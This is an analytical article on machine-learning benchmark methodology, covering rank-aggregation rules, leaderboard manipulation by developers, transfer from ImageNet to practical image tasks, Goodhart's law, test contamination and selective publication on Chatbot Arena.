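Someone who knows that 70% of their work involves ordinary photographs has a reason to weight the tasks accordingly and can ignore rankings that depend on other weights. In most suites, however, equal weights are just a default. If the ranking is highly sensitive to changes in those weights, that is a good reason to distrust small differences in it.

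### When the rankings have structure

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings may follow a pattern that excludes the problematic combinations. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue that well-behaved rankings are often possible. The paper studies pairwise majority, which ranks model A above model B if A beats B on more tasks than B beats A. This rule satisfies independence because the comparison involves no other model. However, it can produce a cycle. In the nine-task example, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

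One pattern that prevents circles is single-peakedness. The models can be arranged along a line so that each task ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. If the line runs by size, for instance, one task might rank the smallest model highest, another the largest, and a third one in between. Among any three models, the one in the middle of the line can never come last. In the nine-task example, each of the three models comes last on some tasks, so no such line exists.

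*Beyond Arrow* treats different measures of performance on one subject, such as accuracy, response time and answer length, as the voters, rather than different tasks. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, a language-model test with 57 subjects, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three such measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. By searching through combinations of measures, Gordienko and colleagues found circles like this in 51 of the subjects.

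They also found that the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. For those combinations, pairwise majority gives a coherent ranking, and adding models can't change the order of the existing ones as long as the rankings stay single-peaked. A new model could break that pattern, so a leaderboard's maintainers would have to check again after each entry.

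Averaging ranks allowed a newly added model to change the order of the others. On one history subject, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The researchers could produce similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Single-peaked task rankings guarantee that pairwise majority produces no cycle, but they are not required. Each of the three fully labelled VTAB networks comes last on some tasks, so their rankings are not single-peaked. Pairwise majority still orders them, with the Exemplar network beating both of the others and the labels-only network beating the rotation network.

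### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can get a model to first place by training on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compute, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tasks it would have to train on to reach first place. They assume that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table gives the median over all models for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, and for MMLU, with results for 22 models.

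| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |

The mean is easier to manipulate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model scores 40% on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 70%. To match the leader, the model needs 24 × 30 = 720 more points. Raising a score to 100% adds 60 points, so perfect scores on 12 tasks are enough.

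Now suppose the suite uses win rates. The model beats half of its many rivals on every task, and the leader beats 95% of them on average. Training on a task can raise the model's win rate there from 50% to at most 100%, however low its original score was, so large gains on a few tasks can't make up for middling ranks on the rest. After training on k tasks, the model's mean win rate is about (k + 0.5 × (24 − k)) / 24, which first reaches the leader's 95% at k = 22.

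Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards.

The medians describe a typical model, but a developer with a strong model needs to train on far fewer tasks to come first. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough for 0.98% of the models (about 44) under the mean and 0.49% (about 22) under the mean win rate. The win rate is still safer, but its advantage is much smaller for the models most likely to compete for first place than the medians suggest. On MMLU, the corresponding shares are 14% and 5%, with wide margins of error because there are only 22 models.

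Assuming perfect scores favours the developer, because real training on test material may raise a score only partway and may harm performance on other tasks. The true numbers are therefore probably higher.

A developer can also manipulate a win rate without training on any test images, by entering a weaker copy of their own network. In the four-network VTAB comparison, the Exemplar network leads the labels-only network by 39 wins to 36. If someone entered a copy of the labels-only network that was very slightly worse on every task, the original would beat the copy on all 19 tasks and the Exemplar network would beat it on only 10, so the labels-only network would lead by 55 to 49. Entering a weaker copy of the rotation network instead would lift that network from third place to first, by 52 to 51.

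One extra entry matters much less among thousands of models, but open leaderboards also attract many near-copies. The 4,507 models in the BIG-Bench Hard data came from only 718 accounts. Adding models doesn't change the other models' mean scores, while the win rate is harder to manipulate by training on the test, so the better choice depends partly on which kind of manipulation is more likely. A win-rate ranking that resists training on the test can still be manipulated if outsiders can submit as many models as they like.

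HELM, a suite for language models, has ranked models by both mean win rate and mean score. It first used mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025 a newer version, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison and can change with small differences in score. Pairwise majority would remove the dependence on other models, but it can produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On both leaderboards in the manipulation study, however, one model beat every other in direct comparison.

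Another option is to count wins only against a fixed panel of reference models. New entries would then not change the order of existing models, but the choice of panel would still affect it.

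## Whether progress on vision benchmarks carries over to practical image tasks

A network that ranks above another under any rule for aggregating scores can still be worse at sorting a hospital's slides or a wildlife survey's photographs. To test whether benchmark gains carry over to other tasks, researchers take networks with known benchmark scores, train each on a task from outside the benchmark, and check whether the higher scorers also do better there. They have done this mostly with ImageNet, the field's main benchmark for about a decade.

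### Twelve datasets from the web

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, fine-tuned 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% on each of 12 other datasets, including ones for classifying dishes, bird species and car models. They converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and averaged the results over the datasets. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. The correlation between a network's average and its ImageNet accuracy was 0.96. It was 0.99 when they froze the networks and trained only a simple classifier on top.

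Both correlations are very strong, but the second, for frozen networks, depends on how the networks were trained on ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all 16 with the same settings. When they used the versions that developers had published, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to a few training techniques that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point. On the other datasets, those techniques affected the performance of frozen networks as much as switching from the worst of the 16 networks to the best. They affected fine-tuned networks much less.

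The team also separated the effects of a network's design and of what it had learned on ImageNet. When they trained the same designs from scratch on each new dataset, the correlation was 0.86 for the five larger datasets but only 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples. On the car dataset, the best network reached 92.7% without pre-training and only 93.3% with it. A better design could therefore help on a new task even when pre-training on ImageNet's pictures did not.

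### Six datasets collected for a purpose

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, observed that all 12 datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. ImageNet's pictures also came from the web, so even success on all of them might be poor evidence about images that nobody posts online. Six of the 12 datasets are also among VTAB's seven natural tasks.

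They therefore chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for a particular use. The tasks were to identify animals in camera-trap pictures, grade diabetic eye disease, locate proteins in cells, detect melanoma, diagnose diseased cassava leaves and classify land use from satellite images. Four came from competitions that organizations had funded on the website Kaggle because they wanted the problems solved.

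Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, with an ImageNet accuracy of 56.5%, and the most accurate was EfficientNet B4, with 83.4%. The researchers tried 60 combinations of training settings for each network on each dataset, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain a bad result.

Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet scores generally did better on the other datasets. AlexNet identified 63.6% of the camera-trap animals, and VGG-13, a 2014 design that scored 71.6% on ImageNet, identified 75.1%. But the trend mostly disappears among the 14 networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The slope in this table is the number of points gained on each dataset per extra point on ImageNet, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

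| Dataset | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in cells | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Camera traps | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Satellite land use | 0.00 | 0.05 |

By this estimate, a network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would score about one point higher on camera traps and a tenth of a point higher on eye disease. On cassava leaves, VGG-13 did best of the 19 networks.

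The published table does not specify which kind of correlation it gives, but recalculating from the individual scores shows that it is Pearson's r, not r², the share of variation explained. With 14 networks, r has to reach about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the six correlations does. Leaving out the weakest networks also tends to lower a correlation, because the remaining networks are more alike. It does not bias the slope in the same way, so the slopes are better evidence.

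The slopes for proteins and camera traps are also uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.30 and 0.18, so the true gain could be zero or quite large. The protein slope also depends heavily on the study's three vision transformers, which had the lowest protein scores of the 14 networks. Without them, the slope falls to 0.12. For cassava and eye disease the standard errors are only about 0.06 and 0.04, so a large gain from better ImageNet networks is unlikely there.

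These correlations are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.96, which came from an average over 12 datasets that cancels much of the noise in each one. For a fairer comparison, the six practical datasets can be put on a common scale and averaged too. Across the 14 networks, their average has a correlation of 0.28 with ImageNet accuracy. With so few networks, the uncertainty range is wide, from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, but 0.96 is far outside it.

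Fang and colleagues checked several other explanations. They found a strong relationship with ImageNet when they used the same procedure on CIFAR-10, a web dataset with only ten categories, so neither their training method nor a small number of categories seems to be responsible. They also found that images in the practical datasets generally differed more from ImageNet's than images in the web datasets did, which fits the idea that web images are a special case. But visual difference alone can't explain the pattern, because the protein images differed the most and had the steepest slope, while the satellite images differed the least of the six and had the flattest.

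Networks that did better on ImageNet showed a clearer advantage on the melanoma images in plain accuracy than in AUC. Fang and colleagues prefer AUC because only 8.8% of the images are malignant, which makes plain accuracy misleading.

### Failed transfer or a solved task?

A flat line can mean that better ImageNet networks have no advantage on a task, or that the task is so easy that every network is already close to the best possible score. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which even a mediocre network gets 99%. To rule out such a ceiling, they used the Kaggle competitions to look for anyone who had done clearly better by other means.

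The eye-disease competition scored entries by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the clinicians' grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalizes an error by the square of its size, so grading a severe case as healthy lowers the score far more than being one grade off. Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with larger images, extra data and more varied image distortions, and it scored 0.896 on the competition's test. Inception-ResNet v2, a newer design that is 4.3 points better on ImageNet, also scored 0.896.

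The newer design, Inception-ResNet v2, had not improved the score, though there was plenty of room for improvement. The best competition entry scored 0.936. It combined several networks, so comparing it with a single network is a little unfair, but one of them was also an Inception-ResNet v2, which scored 0.927 by itself. The same design had gained 0.031 from a better training recipe, which included a different error measure and a different way of pooling features. In a separate test, more varied distortions alone had added about 0.03 to the ResNet-50's score.

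The argument has one gap, because the flat line and the evidence against a ceiling come from different sets of images. Fang and colleagues measured the flat line on 732 images held out from the competition's training data, where the 14 networks scored between 0.913 and 0.930. The evidence against a ceiling comes from the competition's own test, where the same networks scored below 0.87 before the extra training. The held-out images were evidently easier, so the networks may have been closer to a ceiling on them.

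On the satellite dataset, EuroSAT, a ceiling effect is the more likely explanation. Every network that scored above 60% on ImageNet got more than 98.5% of the EuroSAT images right. Zhai and colleagues, who included EuroSAT in VTAB, reached 98.8% on the full dataset without pre-training. The best and worst of Fang's 14 networks were only 0.6 percentage points apart, or about 31 of the 5,400 test images.

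A model's 99% on EuroSAT may well overstate how it would do in a region it has never seen. Fang and colleagues divided the images at random, which can put neighbouring patches of land in both the training set and the test set. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, used a version of EuroSAT that separates the two sets geographically, and the best of 100 models reached 96.5%. They kept the models frozen, however, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

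### Would a more varied suite predict better?

If ImageNet is a weak guide to practical tasks, a mixture of practical tasks might be a better one. To test this on their own data, Fang and colleagues ranked all 19 networks on each dataset, then compared that ranking with the ranking on ImageNet and the ranking by average score on the other five datasets. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

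| Dataset to predict | From ImageNet | From the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Proteins in cells | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Satellite land use | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The practical average was a much better predictor on three datasets, about as good on two and worse on EuroSAT, where the networks showed little real difference. The improvement is surprising because camera-trap animals have little in common with retinas and skin lesions. Part of the shared pattern may come from the training procedure, which was broadly the same throughout. A network that is hard to fine-tune that way would do badly on every dataset. A laboratory that trains its networks similarly would still find this useful to know.

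Zhai and colleagues ran a related test comparing VTAB, which has 19 tasks, with Visual Decathlon, an older suite of ten tasks, nine of which use natural images. The suites share four tasks, so together they have 25 distinct ones. For each task, the researchers ranked 16 networks by accuracy and compared that ranking with the ranking by each suite's mean score. The average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.76 for VTAB and 0.70 for Visual Decathlon.

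They left the task they were predicting out of both means, so no task helped to predict itself, but they kept other tasks that used the same images. When they predicted the ranking for counting objects in computer-drawn scenes, for example, the VTAB mean still included judging distances in those scenes. VTAB also had an advantage because 19 of the 25 tasks were its own, and because its mean covered about twice as many tasks, which reduces chance error even if the extra tasks add no variety. However, the VTAB mean also predicted rankings better on tasks that only Visual Decathlon contained.

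The difference is small. Sixteen networks make 120 pairs, and on a typical task VTAB put about 14 of them in the wrong order, compared with about 18 for Visual Decathlon. This is a modest reason to prefer VTAB, the broader suite, when comparing a wide range of networks, but it is not evidence that VTAB represents practical work, since all 25 tasks in the test came from the same two research benchmarks.

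### What newer models change

All these results are now dated. Fang's 19 networks date from 2012 to 2022, and all learned from ImageNet. Even that study showed a sign that practical tasks could still benefit from general progress. The team also fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a much more varied collection of images and text. The strongest version, which scored 85.4% on ImageNet, beat all 19 networks on all six datasets. On camera traps, it reached 83.2%, compared with 78.5% for the best of the 19.

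It's hard to tell what caused the improvement, because this version of CLIP was also larger than most of its rivals and used more detailed images. Fang and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on CLIP's more varied data and the other on ImageNet. The CLIP version did better on three datasets and worse on the other three, so more varied training data didn't always help.

Progress on standard tests can also exaggerate progress on ordinary photographs. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* reports tests of nearly 100 models on pictures of household objects from around the world. Standard generalization benchmarks tend to use predefined or artificial changes to images. Improvement on ImageNet came with up to 2.5 times as much improvement on these benchmarks as on real differences between regions.

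Recent studies examine in more detail whether benchmark progress carries over to ecological, medical and satellite images. They test networks that extract features from images, not chatbots that answer questions about them, and none uses images from factories.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 models on nine ecology tasks, including identifying fungi, recognizing individual beluga whales and classifying mammal behaviour in drone videos. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores on these tasks. The Spearman correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average score was 0.55, and it fell to 0.42 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.65) among models above 75% on ImageNet. Some of that drop is expected because the second comparison covers a narrower range of models.

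Stevens calculates from these correlations that 22% and 30% of model pairs are ranked in the wrong order, but uses a formula meant for Kendall's tau, a different measure of correlation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true figures are probably closer to 31% and 36%.

Choosing the model with the highest ImageNet score would still have worked well on average, because that model, Google's SigLIP 2, also had the highest mean on the ecological tasks. But among the best models from 11 families, it came first on only one of the nine tasks. BioCLIP 2, a model built for biology, beat it by 12 points on fungi (51.0 against 39.0) despite scoring almost nine points lower on ImageNet. A museum that needs to sort dried plants would also do better with BioCLIP 2, which scored 73.1 on that task against 65.2. Stevens kept all the models frozen, so fine-tuning might change some of these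 results.

The evidence in medicine is similarly mixed. Liu and colleagues found that DINOv3's features degraded on electron microscopy and PET scans as well as on the lymph-node slides, although the model beat some medical models on other tasks. Larger versions of the model and more detailed images did not reliably improve performance.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, suggest that uneven gains come from a mismatch between a model's pre-training task and what the medical task requires. They compared two models on five prostate MRI tasks. One model had been trained to reconstruct missing parts of images, the other to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Their explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't easily separate the effect of the pre-training task from the effects of other differences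 between them.

For satellite images, general progress has carried over. Lehmann and colleagues tested frozen models with a simple classifier on six datasets, giving each model only the red, green and blue channels. ResNet-50 averaged 71.1 and the large DINOv3 averaged 76.8. DINOv3 scored higher on every dataset, by 1.2 to 10.6 points. These results are much more encouraging than the flat trend Fang found for EuroSAT, though EuroSAT again had the smallest gain.

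General models also compete well with those built for satellite work. *DINOv3* reports new best results on 12 of 15 earth-observation tasks for its general and satellite versions, without fine-tuning the networks. But comparisons across papers are unreliable in this field. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers that found 47 cases in which published scores for the same model, benchmark and protocol differed by at least five points, so they ran all their models through the same code. On 14 tasks that required labelling every pixel, the general DINOv3 had the best average rank, and only two of the top ten models came from the specialist satellite families. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) found much the same with full fine-tuning. The specialist models beat ResNet-50 but not larger general models such as ConvNeXt, particularly on detailed colour images.

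The advantage shifts when the task needs information that an ordinary photograph doesn't contain, such as the infrared and other bands that many satellites record. The scores below, from Lehmann and colleagues, measure how well the predicted areas overlap with the true ones.

| Task | DINOv3, large | OlmoEarth v1.2, base |
|---|---|---|
| Floods, from multi-band satellite images | 76.3 | 88.8 |
| Land cover, from detailed colour images | 52.7 | 43.4 |

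OlmoEarth, a model built for satellite data, used all the bands it supports on the flood images, while DINOv3 used only three. Much of OlmoEarth's lead may come from the extra information, not from better visual features. Giving a general model more bands does not solve the problem, at least with frozen features. In the classification tests, 49 of 53 general models did worse when given all the bands. Whatever their average ranks, OlmoEarth is the better choice for an agency that maps floods, and DINOv3 for one that maps land cover from aerial photographs.

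Small differences in performance between the leading models are much less useful for choosing between them. Among the ten best at classifying colour images, the 95% intervals of two models overlapped in 73% of comparisons on a single dataset. The models can differ far more in how much computation they need. When Lehmann and colleagues tested frozen models on outlining buildings, the best one scored 0.9 points higher than a small version of DINOv3 but needed 5.9 times as much computation. They estimate that mapping a million square kilometres on one graphics processor would take 10.6 days with the best model and 1.8 days with the small DINOv3.

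## What happens when developers optimize for the benchmark

For about a decade, researchers kept whatever raised the ImageNet score, so the networks that did well on it were not a random sample of possible designs. A score can become a worse guide to the underlying goal once people try to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government uses them for control.

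*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a score can stop reflecting the ability it is meant to measure. In the regressional mechanism, selecting the highest score also selects for lucky errors. In the extremal mechanism, very high scores occur under conditions where the earlier relationship between score and ability no longer holds. In the causal mechanism, someone changes the score in a way that bypasses the ability. In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different aims exploits the measure, as a developer might who cares more about ranking first than about the test's purpose. Several of these mechanisms often operate together.

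### Selection without any cheating

Picking the highest scorer is enough to make a score misleading, even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose that

score = target + error

where the target and the error are independent and normally distributed across models, and the error averages zero. If a model scores u points above average, its expected advantage on the target is

u × var(target) / (var(target) + var(error))

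With normal distributions, the best prediction of the target from the score is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of the target and the score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of the target, that covariance equals the variance of the target.

If the standard deviation is 3 points for the target and 2 for the error, the fraction is 9 / (9 + 4), or 0.69, so a 10-point lead on the benchmark predicts a 6.9-point lead on the target. The same fraction applies to the gap between two models. A model that leads another by 10 points on the benchmark is almost certainly better on the target, but a model that leads by 2 points has a 28% chance of being worse.

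Choosing the model with the highest benchmark score still helps. Among 20 such models, that model averages 6.7 points above the mean on the benchmark and 4.7 points above the mean on the target. Choosing the model that is best on the target would raise the target figure to 5.6 points.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it by shrinking each score towards the average. Shrinking doesn't change the ranking if every score has the same error variance, but otherwise it can change which model comes first. For example, a score 8 points above average with an error of 2 shrinks to 5.5 points above average, while a score 9 points above average with an error of 4 shrinks to only 3.2.

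El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm.

Rare, large errors in benchmark scores can make a higher-scoring model the worse choice. Suppose one model in a thousand has memorized many of the answers, which adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its ability. A model that scores 10 points above average is very unlikely to be one of these, and its expected advantage in ability is still 6.9 points. At 15 points above average, the chance that the model has memorized answers is 69%, and the expected advantage drops to 0.9 points. At 20 points above average, the expected advantage is close to zero, so a buyer would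 do better to choose the model that scored 10 points above average.

### Extreme scores and redirected effort

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, probably ran into the extremal problem. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model whose solutions all worked might therefore score only about 84%, or somewhat more if the faulty tests accepted some of its solutions. To score higher, it would have to match details that the problem descriptions leave out. An extra point at 80% is therefore more likely than an extra point at 30% to come from matching those details rather than from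 solving more problems.

Developers also shift their work towards whatever the benchmark tests. Suppose the target is the average of two skills and the benchmark tests only one. A team has eight weeks, and w weeks of work on a skill raise it by 5√w points. If the team divides its time evenly, both skills rise by 10 points, and so do the score and the target. If it spends all eight weeks on the tested skill, the score rises by 14.1 points instead of 10, but the target rises by only 7.1.

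Manheim and Garrabrant give a classroom example. Two tests correlate because able pupils do well on both. If a teacher then trains general test-taking skills, the correlation will probably fall. They point out that the pupils aren't necessarily worse off.

People often lump several ways of raising a score together as "overfitting", though the evidence on each is quite different. Reuse means trying many versions of a model on the same test set and keeping what works. Contamination means that test items get into the training data. Training on the test task means using training material that suits the kind of task but doesn't include the test items themselves. Developers can also test several models and publish only the best result.

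### Reusing the same test set

In theory, a test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because models are no longer independent of the test images once researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Luck alone adds little to the best score on a large test. If 1,000 networks all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the best score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would be only about 0.6 percentage points too high. Years of gradual adaptation to those images could inflate scores more.

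In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to check whether repeated tuning on the old ones had inflated scores. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images fell by 11% to 14%, far more than sampling error can explain with 10,000 images. The fall could have come from adaptation to the old images or from the new ones being harder, so the team compared older and newer networks. Newer designs had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same test, so adaptation should have inflated their scores the most, and their lead should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, their lead grew, with each extra point on the old test matched by 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

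The choice of pictures had a large effect. At least ten online workers had looked at each candidate picture and decided whether it belonged to its category. The team used their answers to assemble three versions of the test:

| Pictures chosen | Average share of workers who selected them | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
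| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three versions, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points. Harder pictures could therefore plausibly explain the whole drop.

A slope above 1 is slightly weaker evidence against adaptation than it seems, because harder pictures widen the accuracy gaps between strong networks even if nothing else changes. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each network has a skill and each picture has a difficulty. The model converts accuracies to positions on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On that scale, AlexNet fell by 0.31 (from 56.5% to 44.0%) and the network with the best original score fell by 0.36 (from 82.9% to 72.2%). If the better network had fallen only as far as AlexNet on this scale, it would have scored 73.7%. Adaptation could account for the 1.5-point difference, but that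 is a small part of the 10.7 points the network lost.

The experiment can't rule out that reusing the test images harmed every network equally. It also doesn't show why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may have learned little about the test images because they built mainly on clear improvements. Or standard training may produce such similar networks that few could score much higher on the test images than on new ones.

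### Contamination

Reusing a test leaks a little information with each score, but contamination can give a model the answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects figures for older language models. GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as possibly contaminated, and Llama 2's developers found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. Overlap with the training data doesn't prove that a model remembers an item, but newer evidence is more direct.

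Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, because training gave them details that the tests require but the descriptions omit. This contamination would then help most on the problems with faulty tests, which are the ones that distinguish the leading models from each other.

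*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines 20 benchmarks. Some base models (models that have only been through pre-training) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

Giving no credit for leaked questions can overcorrect, because a model might have answered some of them anyway. Suppose a model can solve 80% of questions unaided and has memorized the answers to a random tenth of the test. Its raw score is 82%, which falls to 72% if the leaked questions are marked wrong. Scoring only the other nine-tenths gives 80%, which matches its unaided ability as long as the leaked questions are as hard as the rest.

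Some developers check their training material for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A check like this can reduce the risk that the new training tasks contain test problems, but it can't detect test problems in the model's pre-training data.

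### Training on the test task

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test, for instance by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much such preparation affects benchmark results. They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared models trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pre-training.

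Newer models might simply have used more computation, so the researchers fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

where C is the computation used in pre-training, c is the level of log C at which a model starts to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

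They then trained every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones. The remaining difference between the two groups was about 0.5 points on each test and not statistically significant.

To test the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the same material. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. Training both groups further removed this lead.

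The researchers also checked whether the format of the questions mattered. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by taking the answer that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorized test items can't easily explain a lead that appears only when the format changes. On MMLU, scoring without listed options cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge was therefore a gain in answering multiple-choice questions.

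The conclusion is less clear for mathematics. Training on 600,000 worked examples may teach a model to solve such problems, as well as familiarizing it with the test. Equal scores afterwards show that older models could catch up through this training, not that the newer models' original ability was fake. The comparison also holds pre-training computation fixed, so it leaves out the savings from running a smaller model. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar pre-training computation, and it is much cheaper to run.

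### Publishing the best of several results

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

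When a developer tests several versions of a model and selects the highest score, that score is too high on average because the scores are noisy. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives 100 points from 10 versions. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the gain fades to zero as new votes arrive.

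The two estimates rest on different assumptions. If 50 versions are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes, a simple approximation gives the luckiest an advantage of about 14 points, close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 points requires versions that differ in quality. In that case, much of the gain would remain after new votes, and the developer would have found the version that Arena users like best, which LMArena considers a good use of the site. A rival who tested only one version would still be at a disadvantage.

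Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from that noise. The gap was larger between two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

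If the site pools new votes with the old ones, the effect of luck shrinks only gradually. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points too high after another 2,000. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. That helps with inflated scores but leaves the unpublished results hidden. The programmer Simon Willison criticized the site's first replies on Twitter for not addressing this, since the public could also use the results of rejected versions to judge how well a company is doing. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. Neither side is neutral, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

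Private testing also gives a company prompts from Arena users, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model three times, with different shares of Arena data. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
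| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results correlated 98.6% with the Arena's rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts, so the experiment is better evidence of narrow improvement than of how many places a company would gain on the Arena.

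### Does training for a coding benchmark improve other coding?

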